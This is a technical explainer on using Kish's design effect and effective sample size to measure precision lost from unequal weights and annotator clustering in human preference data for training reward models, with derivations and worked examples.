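# Kish's design effect and effective sample size in human preference data for reward models

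## Preference judgements, reward models and where unequal weights come from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers to predict which ones people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the standard methods for turning a language model into a usable assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

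The human data consist of judgements. A judgement is one person's recorded choice between two answers to one prompt, and that person is called the annotator. Some judgements often count for more than others in training. This usually reduces precision, because an average that depends heavily on a few judgements is less precise than one that weights them all equally. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem, and they use Leslie Kish's formula for unequal weights, the design effect, to estimate the loss of precision. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives an effective sample size. The formula is attractive for preference data because it needs only the weights, but it makes assumptions about how the weights arose and how the judgements relate to one another, and preference data can violate both.

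### How annotators supply judgements

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early procedure at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two possible responses at each step. Those on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response, while those on a separate task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

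Other projects also record how strong a preference is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the vendor Scale AI send each pair of responses to between three and five annotators. The annotators picked one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce such grades to a simple choice of the better response before training.

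Annotators largely decide for themselves what "better" means. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that the instructions are typically limited, so annotators disagree even when the developer has selected them carefully. OpenAI screened the roughly 40 contractors who worked on its InstructGPT models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Because a single judgement is noisy, developers collect thousands so that the noise averages out.

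### From choices to scores

To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. The link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits of the model, including that it does not allow ties and that it assumes transitive preferences (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to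 C).

Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term, the loss, for each judgement i:

ℓ_i = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose one answer leads by a point. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose that answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. Training lowers the average over all n judgements:

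L = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) / n

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that minimising L amounts to a logistic regression when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. The regression's inputs are the differences between the two answers' features. Much of what statisticians know about weighted regression therefore applies, at least to this simple kind of reward model.

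The weighted version multiplies each judgement's loss by a weight w_i and divides by the total weight:

L_w = (w_1 ℓ_1 + w_2 ℓ_2 + … + w_n ℓ_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Because of the division, only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 1 and 4 give the same fit as weights of 0.25 and 1.

Wang and colleagues used a loss of this kind, in which the multiplier was the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks for reward models, their model trained with the multiplier scored 92.7, against 91.5 for the plain loss. So unequal weights can improve a reward model. Wang and colleagues also describe the multiplier as a form of repeated sampling. This repetition causes a problem for precision, because a judgement with weight 3 affects the fit exactly as three identical judgements would, although an annotator made the choice only once.

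### Where unequal weights come from

The simplest source of unequal weights is an explicit multiplier for annotators whom the developer trusts more. Suppose 50 annotators supply 20 judgements each, for a total of 1,000. Judgements from 40 of them have weight 1, and judgements from the other ten, who are specialists, have weight 4. The specialists supply 200 judgements, a fifth of the total, but these carry 800 of the 1,600 units of weight, or half. The report uses this example throughout.

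A multiplier for trusted annotators is a stylised example, since published projects do not always give their experts more weight, even when they could. In MultiPref, a public dataset, two experts and two crowdworkers judge every pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) combines the four judgements by majority vote, so an expert counts for no more than a crowdworker. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to such a multiplier in published practice. Its method learns each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement and scales the training loss accordingly. Weights can also be assigned to judgements regardless of who made them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that calculates a weight for each training pair, intended to make a reward model rely less on surface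 cues.

Demographic adjustment starts by giving each annotator a weight. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use PRISM, a public dataset that records its annotators' demographics. They weight each annotator by the chance that a lottery would select them for a citizens' panel representative of US adults, then divide that weight equally among the annotator's judgements. The division stops prolific annotators from dominating, but it makes the weights of single judgements more unequal. If two annotators have the same chance of selection but one supplied 10 judgements and the other 40, each of the first annotator's judgements has four times the weight of each of the second's. The paper applies these weights in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on judgements without a separate reward model.

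Rankings can also give prompts unequal weight. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of four yields 6 pairs while a ranking of nine yields 36. Lambert explains that OpenAI divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs so that prompts with long rankings would not dominate. This gave prompts equal weight, but a pair from a ranking of four then counted six times as much as a pair from a ranking of nine.

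Mixing datasets can give judgements unequal weights even when nobody sets an explicit multiplier. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and in one experiment added judgements of summaries. Suppose a developer has 9,000 judgements of one kind and 1,000 of another, and draws half of every training batch from each. Each judgement in the smaller set then has nine times the weight of one in the larger set.

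Filtering gives the removed comparisons a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks where annotators' grades differed too much, and also the 22% of samples where the grades averaged out to no preference. Agreement between annotators, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 means perfect agreement, 0 no more than chance), rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter removed the disagreements. The remaining pairs also no longer represent all the comparisons the vendor sent out, because the hard cases are missing.

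Repetition has the opposite effect, even when nobody intends it. Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated images, collected online. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that 34.9% of its entries use prompts that occur more than 50 times, though these make up only 4.7% of distinct prompts. Each of these prompts has on average about eleven times as many entries as each of the others, so training a reward model on the raw file gives a few popular prompts disproportionate weight.

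Finally, some annotators do more work than others. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that five of 56 contractors provided around half of the data for OpenAI's web-browsing model. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that 20 people contributed 80% of the dataset of Bai and colleagues. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in the released version of that dataset. If the 80% share holds there too, each of the 20 supplied about 6,800 judgements on average, and each of the other 95 about 360. If every judgement in such a dataset has weight 1, a formula that uses only the weights of single judgements will not detect this inequality, which appears only when the weights are added up for each annotator.

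### Which datasets identify their annotators

To add up weights by annotator, an analyst needs to know which judgements came from the same person. A consistent, anonymous ID for each annotator is enough, but few public datasets include one. The table draws on the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who also built the Community Alignment dataset, and on the description of MultiPref by Kaufmann and colleagues.

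| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators identifiable? | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data | 169,352 | 115 | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | Yes | 4 |

Huang and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 has several annotators for each pair but does not identify them, and that many other open datasets also lack annotator identities. Among the datasets that do identify annotators, PRISM includes detailed demographics, but its median annotator supplied only 19 comparisons, compared with 67 in Community Alignment. PRISM also has only one annotator per prompt, so an analyst cannot separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts. That separation is possible in MultiPref and in the overlapping part of Community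 Alignment, where several people judged the same prompt.

The situation is worse for models in everyday use. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. In most cases, only the developer can calculate the design effect and effective sample size.

### What precision means

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a new assistant to an old one. The target quantity, which is the number the data are meant to estimate, is the share of choices in which a stated population, say US adults, would pick the new assistant's answer. The developer draws 100 people at random, and each compares one pair of answers. If 60 pick the new assistant's answer, the estimated win rate is 60%.

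A different 100 people might have given 55% or 66%. The variance of an estimate measures this spread as the average squared distance between the estimate and its long-run mean, over many imagined repetitions of the study. If the true share is p, a single judgement, counted as 1 for the new assistant and 0 for the old, has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p = 0.6. The average of n independent judgements then has variance 0.24/n, or 0.0024 for 100 judgements. The standard error is the square root of the variance, here 0.049 or about five percentage points. It is the typical size of the error, in the same units as the win rate. Quadrupling the data halves the standard error, so with 400 judgements it falls to about 2.4 points.

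All of this requires the judgements to be independent, meaning that once the true share is known, knowing one judgement does not help to predict another. Judgements by people drawn separately at random come close to this. When one person who dislikes long answers makes twenty judgements, knowing some of them does help to predict the others.

Weights can change what an average estimates as well as its precision. If the ordinary annotators among the 50 pick the new assistant 55% of the time and the specialists pick it 70% of the time, the plain average of the 1,000 judgements is 58%. The weighted average, in which the specialists have half the weight, is 62.5%. Collecting more judgements would not make the two figures converge, because they estimate different things, so the developer has to decide which one to estimate.

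Half of the developer's weighted figure rests on only 200 judgements, so it will usually vary more from one repetition to the next than a plain average of 1,000 would. Kish's formula gives the number of independent, equally weighted judgements that would have the same precision. It applies to the simplest case, in which the weights are unrelated to what people prefer and every judgement is independent of the rest.

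## Kish's formula for unequal weights

Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Survey organisations rarely pick people one at a time from a complete list of the population. They may interview several households in one village to save on travel, or take extra people from a small region so that they can report on it separately. The variance of an average is then no longer the variance of a single answer divided by n. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys, give Kish's general definition:

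design effect = (variance of the estimate under the actual design) / (variance of the estimate from a simple random sample of the same size)

A design effect of 2 means that the estimate has twice the variance it would have had with a simple random sample of the same number of people. Kish later distinguished two versions of the ratio, depending on whether the random sample in the denominator could include the same person twice. The distinction matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the population, so it hardly affects a sample of 1,000 judgements from the millions that people could have made.

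The 1965 book also contains formulas for the precision lost to unequal weights and to clustering (correlation between people sampled from the same place). Its weighting formula was for a sample divided into strata, groups whose members all have the same weight. The more familiar version, which needs only a list of weights, appears in Kish's 1992 paper "Weighting for Unequal Pi", where P_i is the probability of selecting person i. Kish obtained it by treating each observation as a separate stratum. Some papers cite "Kish (1965)" for the effect of unequal weights and others cite "Kish (1992)", but these citations usually refer to the same formula. Park and Lee, writing in The Survey Statistician (2002), cite both works, and Kalton and colleagues note that many of the relationships in the 1992 paper had been in print for decades.

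### Deriving the formula

Let y_i be 1 if judgement i favours the new assistant and 0 if it favours the old one. The weighted win rate is

ȳ_w = (w_1 y_1 + … + w_n y_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) = Σw_i y_i / Σw_i

where Σ means a sum over all n judgements. Finding the variance of this average takes three steps, and each of them needs an assumption.

**Fixed weights.** Suppose the weights would be the same in every imagined repetition of the study, so that only the judgements change. The total weight is then a constant, and dividing by a constant divides the variance by its square:

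Var(ȳ_w) = Var(Σw_i y_i) / (Σw_i)²

This holds if the developer decides on weights of 1 and 4 before anyone has judged anything, but not if the developer calculates the weights from the judgements, as in methods that learn each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement. The error can go in either direction. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, consider a survey in which everyone is equally likely to respond. The correct weights are then all equal, yet weights estimated from the observed response rates can give a more precise average if the groups used for weighting differ in their answers.

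**No correlation.** The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, plus a covariance term for every pair. If no two judgements are correlated, all the covariance terms are zero:

Var(Σw_i y_i) = Σw_i² Var(y_i)

The weights are squared because variance is an average of squared distances. A judgement with weight 4 moves the sum four times as far as one with weight 1, and adds sixteen times as much variance. The formula also assumes that judgements are uncorrelated, which is a large assumption for preference data. In the running example, 1,000 judgements form 499,500 pairs, and in 9,500 of them both judgements come from the same annotator.

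**Equal variances.** If every judgement has the same variance σ², it can come outside the sum:

Σw_i² Var(y_i) = σ² Σw_i²

(Here σ² is a variance, unrelated to the logistic function σ in the Bradley–Terry model.) For a choice between two answers the variance is p(1 − p), so it differs between judgements only if p does. Even then it may not differ much. Kalton and colleagues point out that the variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and still 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8. The assumption of equal variance is poor when some groups of judgements are nearly unanimous and others are evenly split.

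Putting the steps together gives

Var(ȳ_w) = σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)²

A plain average of n independent judgements has variance σ²/n. The design effect is the first variance divided by the second, and σ² cancels:

design effect = n Σw_i² / (Σw_i)²

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, do the same calculation for judgements that may be correlated within clusters. They wanted to show what model would justify Kish's combined formula for weights and clusters, which he had proposed largely on intuition. When the correlation is zero, their result reduces to the formula above.

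Survey statisticians often write the design effect in terms of the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Let w̄ be the mean weight. The variance of the weights is their mean square minus the square of their mean:

s_w² = Σw_i²/n − w̄²

Adding w̄² to both sides and dividing by w̄² turns the right-hand side into Σw_i²/(n w̄²). This is the design effect, because n w̄² equals (Σw_i)²/n. The left-hand side becomes 1 + s_w²/w̄², so

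design effect = 1 + CV²

The variance here uses n in the denominator. Many spreadsheets and statistics packages use n − 1 by default, which makes the result slightly too large.

A squared number cannot be negative, so the formula never gives a design effect below 1, and it gives exactly 1 when all the weights are equal. If one judgement has all the weight, n_eff is 1 however many others are in the file. A judgement with weight zero adds nothing to Σw_i or Σw_i², so counting it leaves n_eff unchanged but raises the design effect. For example, if a filter keeps 900 of 1,000 judgements at equal weight, n_eff is 900 either way, but the design effect is 1 if the analyst counts only the 900 and 1.11 if the analyst counts all 1,000.

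### The running example

In the running example, 800 judgements have weight 1 and 200 have weight 4. The two sums are

Σw_i = 800 × 1 + 200 × 4 = 1,600

Σw_i² = 800 × 1² + 200 × 4² = 4,000

and therefore

design effect = 1,000 × 4,000 / 1,600² = 1.5625

n_eff = 1,600² / 4,000 = 640

The other form of the formula gives the same result. The weights have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so their CV is 0.75, and 1 + 0.75² is 1.5625.

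The developer keeps all 1,000 judgements, but with unequal weights they give only as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. The weighted win rate is the average of two group averages, one from the 800 ordinary judgements and one from the 200 specialist judgements, each counting for half. Their variances are σ²/800 and σ²/200. Halving a number quarters its variance, so the total is (σ²/800 + σ²/200)/4, which equals σ²/640. The 200 specialist judgements contribute four fifths of this variance, so the precision of the other 800 does little to reduce it.

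If the win rate is 60%, a single judgement has variance 0.24, and the standard errors are

plain average: √(0.24 / 1,000) = 0.0155

weighted average: √(0.24 / 640) = 0.0194

The standard error of the weighted average is 25% larger than it would be with equal weights, because the standard error grows with the square root of the design effect and √1.5625 is 1.25. The margin of a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) grows from 3.0 percentage points to 3.8. To get back to 3.0 points with the same mixture of weights, the developer would need about 1,563 judgements.

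The loss depends strongly on how much extra weight the specialists receive:

| Weight of a specialist's judgement | Specialists' share of total weight | Design effect | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.11 | 900 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.56 | 640 |
| 10 | 71% | 2.65 | 377 |
| 100 | 96% | 4.62 | 216 |

Doubling the specialists' weight reduces the effective sample size by only a tenth. As the weight rises further, n_eff falls towards 200, the number of judgements the specialists supplied, because the ordinary annotators eventually have almost no influence.

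As with the training loss, only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies both (Σw_i)² and Σw_i² by c², which cancels. For instance, with weights of 0.25 and 1 instead of 1 and 4, Σw_i is 400 and Σw_i² is 250, and 400²/250 is again 640.

Unlike Kish's effective sample size, the total weight depends on the scale of the weights, so it is a bad substitute for the sample size. Some statistical software offers "frequency weights", which treat a judgement with weight 4 as four separate judgements. Here, that option would give a sample size of 1,600 and a standard error of 0.0122, which is smaller than the standard error of the unweighted average of the 1,000 real judgements. If the developer then multiplied all the weights by ten, the reported standard error would fall to 0.0039 without any new data.

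### The largest possible loss

A developer may know the range of the weights before knowing how many judgements will receive each one. The range alone is enough to put a ceiling on the design effect. Suppose every weight lies between 1 and R. Then w_i − 1 and R − w_i are both at least zero, and so is their product:

(w_i − 1)(R − w_i) ≥ 0

Multiplying out and rearranging gives an upper limit on each squared weight:

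w_i² ≤ (1 + R) w_i − R

Averaging over all the judgements and dividing by w̄² turns the left-hand side into the design effect:

design effect ≤ (1 + R)/w̄ − R/w̄²

The right-hand side is a quadratic in 1/w̄. It reaches its highest value when 1/w̄ = (1 + R)/2R, and substituting that value gives

design effect ≤ (1 + R)² / 4R

The design effect reaches this ceiling only if every weight is either 1 or R and a fraction 1/(1 + R) of the judgements have weight R. The mean weight is then 2R/(1 + R), and the two groups have equal total weight. For R = 4, the fraction is one fifth and the ceiling is 25/16, or 1.5625. The running example meets these conditions, so it is the worst case for weights that differ by a factor of up to four. With 500 specialist judgements out of 1,000, n_eff would be 735, and with 50 it would be 756.

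A table by Kalton and colleagues, calculated for surveys with two strata, shows the same pattern. For every ratio of weights, the design effect is largest when each stratum has half the population. Its values for that case match the ceiling:

| Largest weight divided by smallest (R) | Highest possible design effect | Lowest possible n_eff per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 889 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 750 |
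| 4 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 556 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 331 |
| 20 | 5.51 | 181 |

Because the scale of the weights does not matter, R can be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest in any set of positive weights. By this formula, the multipliers of 1 to 3 that Wang and colleagues applied to strong preferences could reduce the effective sample size by at most a quarter. Mixing datasets can reduce it much more. In the earlier mixture of 9,000 and 1,000 judgements, the weights differ by a factor of nine, the design effect is 2.78, and the effective sample size is 3,600. This is also the worst case for its ratio, because drawing equal halves from two datasets always gives them equal total weight.

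The ceiling is most useful when it is low, because the developer can then stop worrying about the weights. When it is high, the actual design effect may be much lower. For example, if one judgement in 10,000 has weight 20 and the rest have weight 1, the ceiling is 5.51 but the design effect is 1.04.

### What Kish meant by haphazard weights

Kish called weights "haphazard" if they are unrelated to the mean or the variance of whatever the survey measures. The word is a little misleading, since such weights can result from careful planning. Kalton and colleagues describe surveys that select households with equal probability and then interview one person in each. Once a household is selected, someone who lives alone is certain to get the interview, while someone in a household of four has a one-in-four chance and so needs four times the weight. These weights are haphazard if the survey asks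 about something unrelated to household size, but not if it asks how crowded people's homes are.

Whether weights are haphazard therefore depends on the question as well as on the weights, and no calculation on the weights alone can settle it. Kalton and colleagues show how much this can matter with a country of two regions, one of which has 80% of the population. The survey interviews 1,000 people in each region, so people in the large region have four times the weight. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.36. The actual design effect for a yes-or-no question depends on how people in each region answer:

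| "Yes" in the large region | "Yes" in the small region | Kish's formula | Actual design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.36 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the survey is more precise than a simple random sample of 2,000 people, a result the formula can never give. This is partly because people in the large region nearly all give the same answer, so 1,000 interviews are enough there, even with a high weight on each. The survey also fixes the number of interviews in each region. A simple random sample would by chance include too many people from one region, which adds variance when the regions disagree. Kalton and colleagues still consider the formula adequate for most planning when the variances differ only somewhat, and the first two rows support this.

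*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025), a guide to a statistics package, gives a more extreme example. To estimate total spending by mental health organisations, Zipf and Valliant drew 50 from a list, giving those with more beds a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.26, equivalent to a simple random sample of only eight organisations. A measure by Bruce Spencer, which accounts for the relationship between spending and the chance of selection, gives 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of 70. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because Spencer's is for a total and Kish's is for an average. But the main reason for the gap is that large organisations spend more, so selecting them more often was a sensible way to estimate spending. Zipf and Valliant call the assumptions behind Kish's formula "extremely restrictive"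 and say it is popular because it is easy to compute.

Little and Vartivarian treat the formula as a rule of thumb that works well when the variables behind the weights have little to do with the answers. They add that it doesn't account for bias reduction, the usual purpose of weighting. A high design effect therefore doesn't prove that the unweighted average would have been better, since a precise average can still estimate the wrong quantity. Developers who give specialists more weight generally expect them to judge differently, so these weights are often related to the answers.

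### One number for every question

The formula depends only on the weights, because σ² cancelled in the derivation. It therefore gives the same design effect for every average that uses all 1,000 judgements with the same weights. In the running example, the design effect is 1.5625 for both the new assistant's win rate and the share of choices in which annotators picked the longer answer. The standard errors can differ. If annotators picked the longer answer 90% of the time, the variance of a single judgement would be 0.09, and unequal weights would again raise the standard error by 25%, from 0.0095 to 0.0119.

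Kish saw removing the units and the sample size as an advantage because a design effect could then be, as he wrote in 1995, "generalizable (transferable) to other statistics and to other surveys". Park and Lee argue in The Survey Statistician that statements like this led people to apply the formula too widely. The formula does not hold even for an estimated total, such as the number of people in a country who would prefer the new assistant. Using data from NHANES, a large American health survey, Zipf and Valliant estimated the variances directly and found a design effect of 2.04 for average body mass index and 20.7 for total body mass index, with the same people and weights.

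Henry and Valliant, in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* (2015), credit Kish's 1992 paper with noting that the measure ignores which variable an analyst is studying and can misstate the effect of unequal weights. They advise caution when a survey's designers have deliberately linked the weights to what they want to measure.

The single number is still a convenient summary of a set of weights, and some recent AI research uses it that way. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) studied one million personas, fictional Koreans that Nvidia had generated as material for AI systems, and weighted them to match official statistics on sex, age and province. Two weighting methods gave design effects of 1.0017 and 1.0021, so n_eff was above 997,000 in both cases. Such a small loss was predictable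 because the largest weight under the second method, which produced the wider range, was only 1.41 times the smallest, and that ratio limits the design effect to 1.03. Song and Hong describe the measure as an approximate index of the precision lost to unequal weights alone. They avoid calling the million records a sample size because the personas are not real people, and an n_eff of 997,000 does not mean that the file contains the opinions of 997,000 Koreans.

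## Judgements correlated within annotators and groups

Kish's weights-only formula gives the running example an effective sample size of 640, assuming that no two of the 1,000 judgements are correlated. But the judgements come from 50 people, who made twenty each. One annotator's judgements all reflect the same tastes, and annotators who work for the same vendor (a company that supplies annotators) may share training, instructions and a supervisor. Another judgement from the same person or vendor therefore usually adds less information than one from somebody new.

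Survey statisticians measure dependence within clusters with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two judgements from the same cluster. A cluster can be all the judgements by one annotator, from one vendor or on one prompt. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) equivalently defines ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

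Suppose the new assistant wins 60% of the time overall, and ρ_a, the correlation between two judgements by the same annotator, is 0.1. A single judgement has variance 0.24, and differences between annotators account for a tenth of that, or 0.024. The assistant's win rate therefore varies between annotators with a standard deviation of √0.024, or about 15 percentage points. One annotator who picks the new assistant 45% of the time and another who picks it 75% would both be unremarkable.

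### Kish's formula for clusters

The simplest case has equal weights and b judgements in every cluster. Each judgement shares its cluster with b − 1 others and has covariance ρσ² with each of them, so the covariance terms are no longer zero:

Var(Σy_i) = nσ² + n(b − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (b − 1)ρ]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, and dividing that by σ²/n gives the formula in Kish's 1965 book:

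design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

With 20 judgements per annotator and ρ_a = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. If the 50 annotators all had equal weight, their 1,000 judgements would be as precise as 345 independent ones. The same total can be worth much more or much less, depending on how many people supply it:

| Annotators | Judgements from each | Design effect (ρ_a = 0.1) | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
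| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 714 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 5 | 200 | 20.9 | 48 |

Because the formula multiplies ρ by b − 1, even a weak correlation can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the formula to a workforce of 1,000 in clusters of 200, using a range of assumed correlations because nobody had measured the real one directly. With ρ = 0.02, the design effect would be 4.98 and the effective sample size 201. The paper also distinguishes this loss of precision from bias. If something shifts many annotators' choices in the same direction, the average shifts by the same amount whether or not their judgements are correlated, but correlation makes the shift harder to measure.

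Unlike the weights-only formula, this one can give a different answer for every question, because ρ depends on what the analyst is measuring. In Kalton and colleagues' examples from household surveys, where the clusters are places such as villages, ρ is near zero for age and sex but high for access to a clinic in the village, since either everyone has it or nobody does. Annotators might likewise differ little in how often they prefer the new assistant but a lot in how often they prefer the longer answer.

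### Kish's combined formula

Kish combined the two formulas in 1987, in a question-and-answer column in *Survey Statistician No.17*, a newsletter of the International Association of Survey Statisticians. A reader had asked how to use design effects when a sample has both clusters and heavily unequal weights. Kish proposed multiplying the two factors:

design effect = [n Σw_i² / (Σw_i)²] × [1 + (b̄ − 1)ρ]

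Here b̄ is the average cluster size. Kish warned that the treatment "may be incomplete and imperfect". He also noted that the cluster formula holds strictly only for clusters of equal size, although it had been "stretched" in practice to average sizes.

In the running example, the weighting factor is 1.5625 and the clustering factor is 2.9. Their product is 4.53, which gives an effective sample size of 221. The margin of error for a 60% win rate is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for weighting alone.

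Kish wanted analysts to separate the effects of weighting and clustering, and complained that the losses attributed to clustering in some published surveys probably came mostly from weights. An analyst who knew only that the design effect was 4.53 and ignored the weights would solve 1 + 19ρ = 4.53 and get ρ ≈ 0.19, almost twice its true value.

Analysing only part of the data can also reduce the clustering factor while leaving the weighting factor unchanged. Suppose a quarter of every annotator's judgements concern computer code. The weights are as unequal among these 250 judgements as among all 1,000, so the weighting factor is still 1.5625. But each annotator now supplies only five judgements, so the clustering factor falls to 1.4. The effective sample size is 250/(1.5625 × 1.4), or 114, which is about half that of the full data. Kalton and colleagues report that such calculations tend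 to underestimate the design effect slightly, partly because real subsets are rarely spread so evenly. Kish later suggested increasing the term (b̄ − 1)ρ by 20% or 30% to correct for this.

Design effects for separate groups cannot simply be averaged, either. Weights are equal among the ten specialists and among the 40 ordinary annotators, so each group has a design effect of 2.9. The design effect for everyone together is 4.53 because weights also differ between the groups. Gabler, Haeder and Lynn, in Statistics Canada's journal *Survey Methodology* (2006), describe the same effect in Germany's part of the European Social Survey, which sampled the east of the country more heavily than the west. They predicted design effects of 1.39 and 1.35 for the two parts, but 1.51 for the whole country.

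### The 1999 proof

Kalton and colleagues write that there is "little theoretical justification" for multiplying the factors, and recommend it only when the weights are random or nearly so. The main exception they mention is the proof by Gabler and colleagues, who start from a simple model. Every judgement has variance σ², two judgements from the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and two from different clusters have covariance zero. The weights are fixed in advance. The variance of the weighted sum is then

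Var(Σw_i y_i) = σ² [Σw_i² + ρ × (the sum of w_i w_j over all pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster)]

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. It has a shortcut. Let W_c be the total weight of cluster c. Multiplying out W_c² produces every product w_i w_j within the cluster, including each weight multiplied by itself. Subtracting those squares leaves the pairs, so over all clusters the sum is ΣW_c² − Σw_i². Substituting this and taking out Σw_i² gives

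Var(Σw_i y_i) = σ² Σw_i² [1 + (b* − 1)ρ]

where

b* = ΣW_c² / Σw_i²

The last step is to divide by (Σw_i)², to turn the sum into an average, and then by σ²/n:

design effect = [n Σw_i² / (Σw_i)²] × [1 + (b* − 1)ρ]

This formula is exact under the model and differs from Kish's only in using b* instead of the average cluster size. In the running example, an ordinary annotator has a total weight of 20 and a specialist has 80, so ΣW_c² is 40 × 20² + 10 × 80², or 80,000. Dividing by 4,000 gives b* = 20, the same as the average cluster size, so the figure of 221 is exact.

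The result changes if the same weights are assigned to different judgements. Suppose that important prompts, rather than trusted annotators, get a weight of 4, and that each annotator judges 16 ordinary prompts and four important ones. There are still 800 judgements with weight 1 and 200 with weight 4, so the weights-only formula still gives 640. But every annotator now has a total weight of 32, b* is 12.8, and the effective sample size is 294. Kish's formula, which still uses 20 instead of b*, gives 221 and so overstates the loss.

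Gabler and colleagues then look for an upper limit on b*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of b_c numbers is at most b_c times the sum of their squares. For a cluster of b_c judgements,

W_c² ≤ b_c × (the sum of w_i² in cluster c)

with equality when all the weights in the cluster are the same. Adding up the clusters and dividing by Σw_i² gives

b* ≤ b_w = Σ_c [b_c × (the sum of w_i² in cluster c)] / Σw_i²

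b_w is the average cluster size, with each cluster weighted by its sum of squared weights. If all clusters have the same size, b_w equals that size and Kish's formula cannot understate the loss. The abstract calls the formula "a conservative value for the actual design effect" without stating this condition. When cluster sizes differ, b_w can be much larger than the plain average, and using the plain average in Kish's formula can greatly understate the loss.

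### Clusters of different sizes

With equal weights, b* and b_w both equal Σb_c²/Σb_c, an average in which larger clusters count more. This is the expected size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen judgement. Kalton and colleagues, who credit this version to a 1980 paper by Holt, give the example of five clusters with 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 members. The plain average is 20 and the weighted average is 26. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 2.25, whereas using the plain average would give 1.95.

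The gap can be much wider in a real survey. Lynn and Gabler (*Survey Methodology*, 2005) calculated b* for 15 countries in the first round of the European Social Survey. In 14 of them, b* was within 1.2 of the plain average. In Norway, where cluster sizes varied greatly, the plain average was 18.7 and b* was 44.1. With ρ = 0.02, the survey planners' default, Norway's design effect is 1.86 using b*, compared with 1.35 using the plain average.

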